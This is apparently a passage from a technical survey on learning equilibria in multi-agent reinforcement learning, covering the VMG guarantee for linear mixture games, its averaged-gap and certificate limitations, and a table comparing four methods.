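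Yang and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear mixture games. A human driver might fit this assumption if their behaviour mixed three known driving styles in unknown proportions. The total deviation gap after $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, so about $md^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With two players ($m=2$), ten known models ($d=10$), five steps ($H=5$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 2.5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of states, which can be very large but must be finite. The proof also requires $\alpha$ to be roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T/H}$, so the learner must fix the number of rounds in advance.

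The guarantee bounds the average gap over players, not the largest. For a Nash equilibrium, no player's gap is negative, so the largest gap is at most $m$ times the average. But a player's CCE gap can be negative. If one player could gain 0.2 by deviating and the other would lose 0.3, the average gap is −0.05 and the policy meets the guarantee, even though the first player has a reason to deviate.

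Yang and colleagues cover Nash equilibria and CCEs, but not CEs. VMG computes best replies without using the recommendations, so it could accept a policy like the altered traffic light. A version for CEs could use each player's best strategy modification instead, in the formula and in the extra episodes. The players would still test their best deviations under the new model, so the proof might carry over, but nobody appears to have published such a version.

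VMG does not compute upper or lower values, so it provides no certificate. The learner therefore has to return a randomly chosen policy or test the policies separately.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Method | What the learner computes | Main assumptions | Equilibria covered by proof | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based bonus | One regression per step for each bound, and a CCE at each visited state | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | Nash, in two-player zero-sum games | Yes |
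| H-MARL | Most and least favourable dynamics for each policy, and a CCE over whole policies | Calibrated intervals and smooth dynamics | CCE | In theory, but not with the sampled version |
| MAMEX | A separate maximization over models for each player and policy, and an equilibrium over whole policies | True model in the class, and a small decoupling coefficient | Nash, CCE and CE | Not provided, though one seems possible |
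| VMG | One tilted model, an equilibrium and $m$ best replies | Linear mixture of known models | Nash and CCE, with the gap averaged over players | No |

MAMEX is the only one of the four with a proof for CEs, but its equilibrium computation is infeasible except in very small games. Feature-based bonuses are the most practical starting point for a CE with a certificate, because they keep the small stage games and need only ordinary regression. But if the features describe the game poorly, the bonuses still shrink as data accumulate, so the certificate can become small while a large deviation gap remains, a risk that a table avoids. New trials of deviations from the policy's recommendations can reveal this error.
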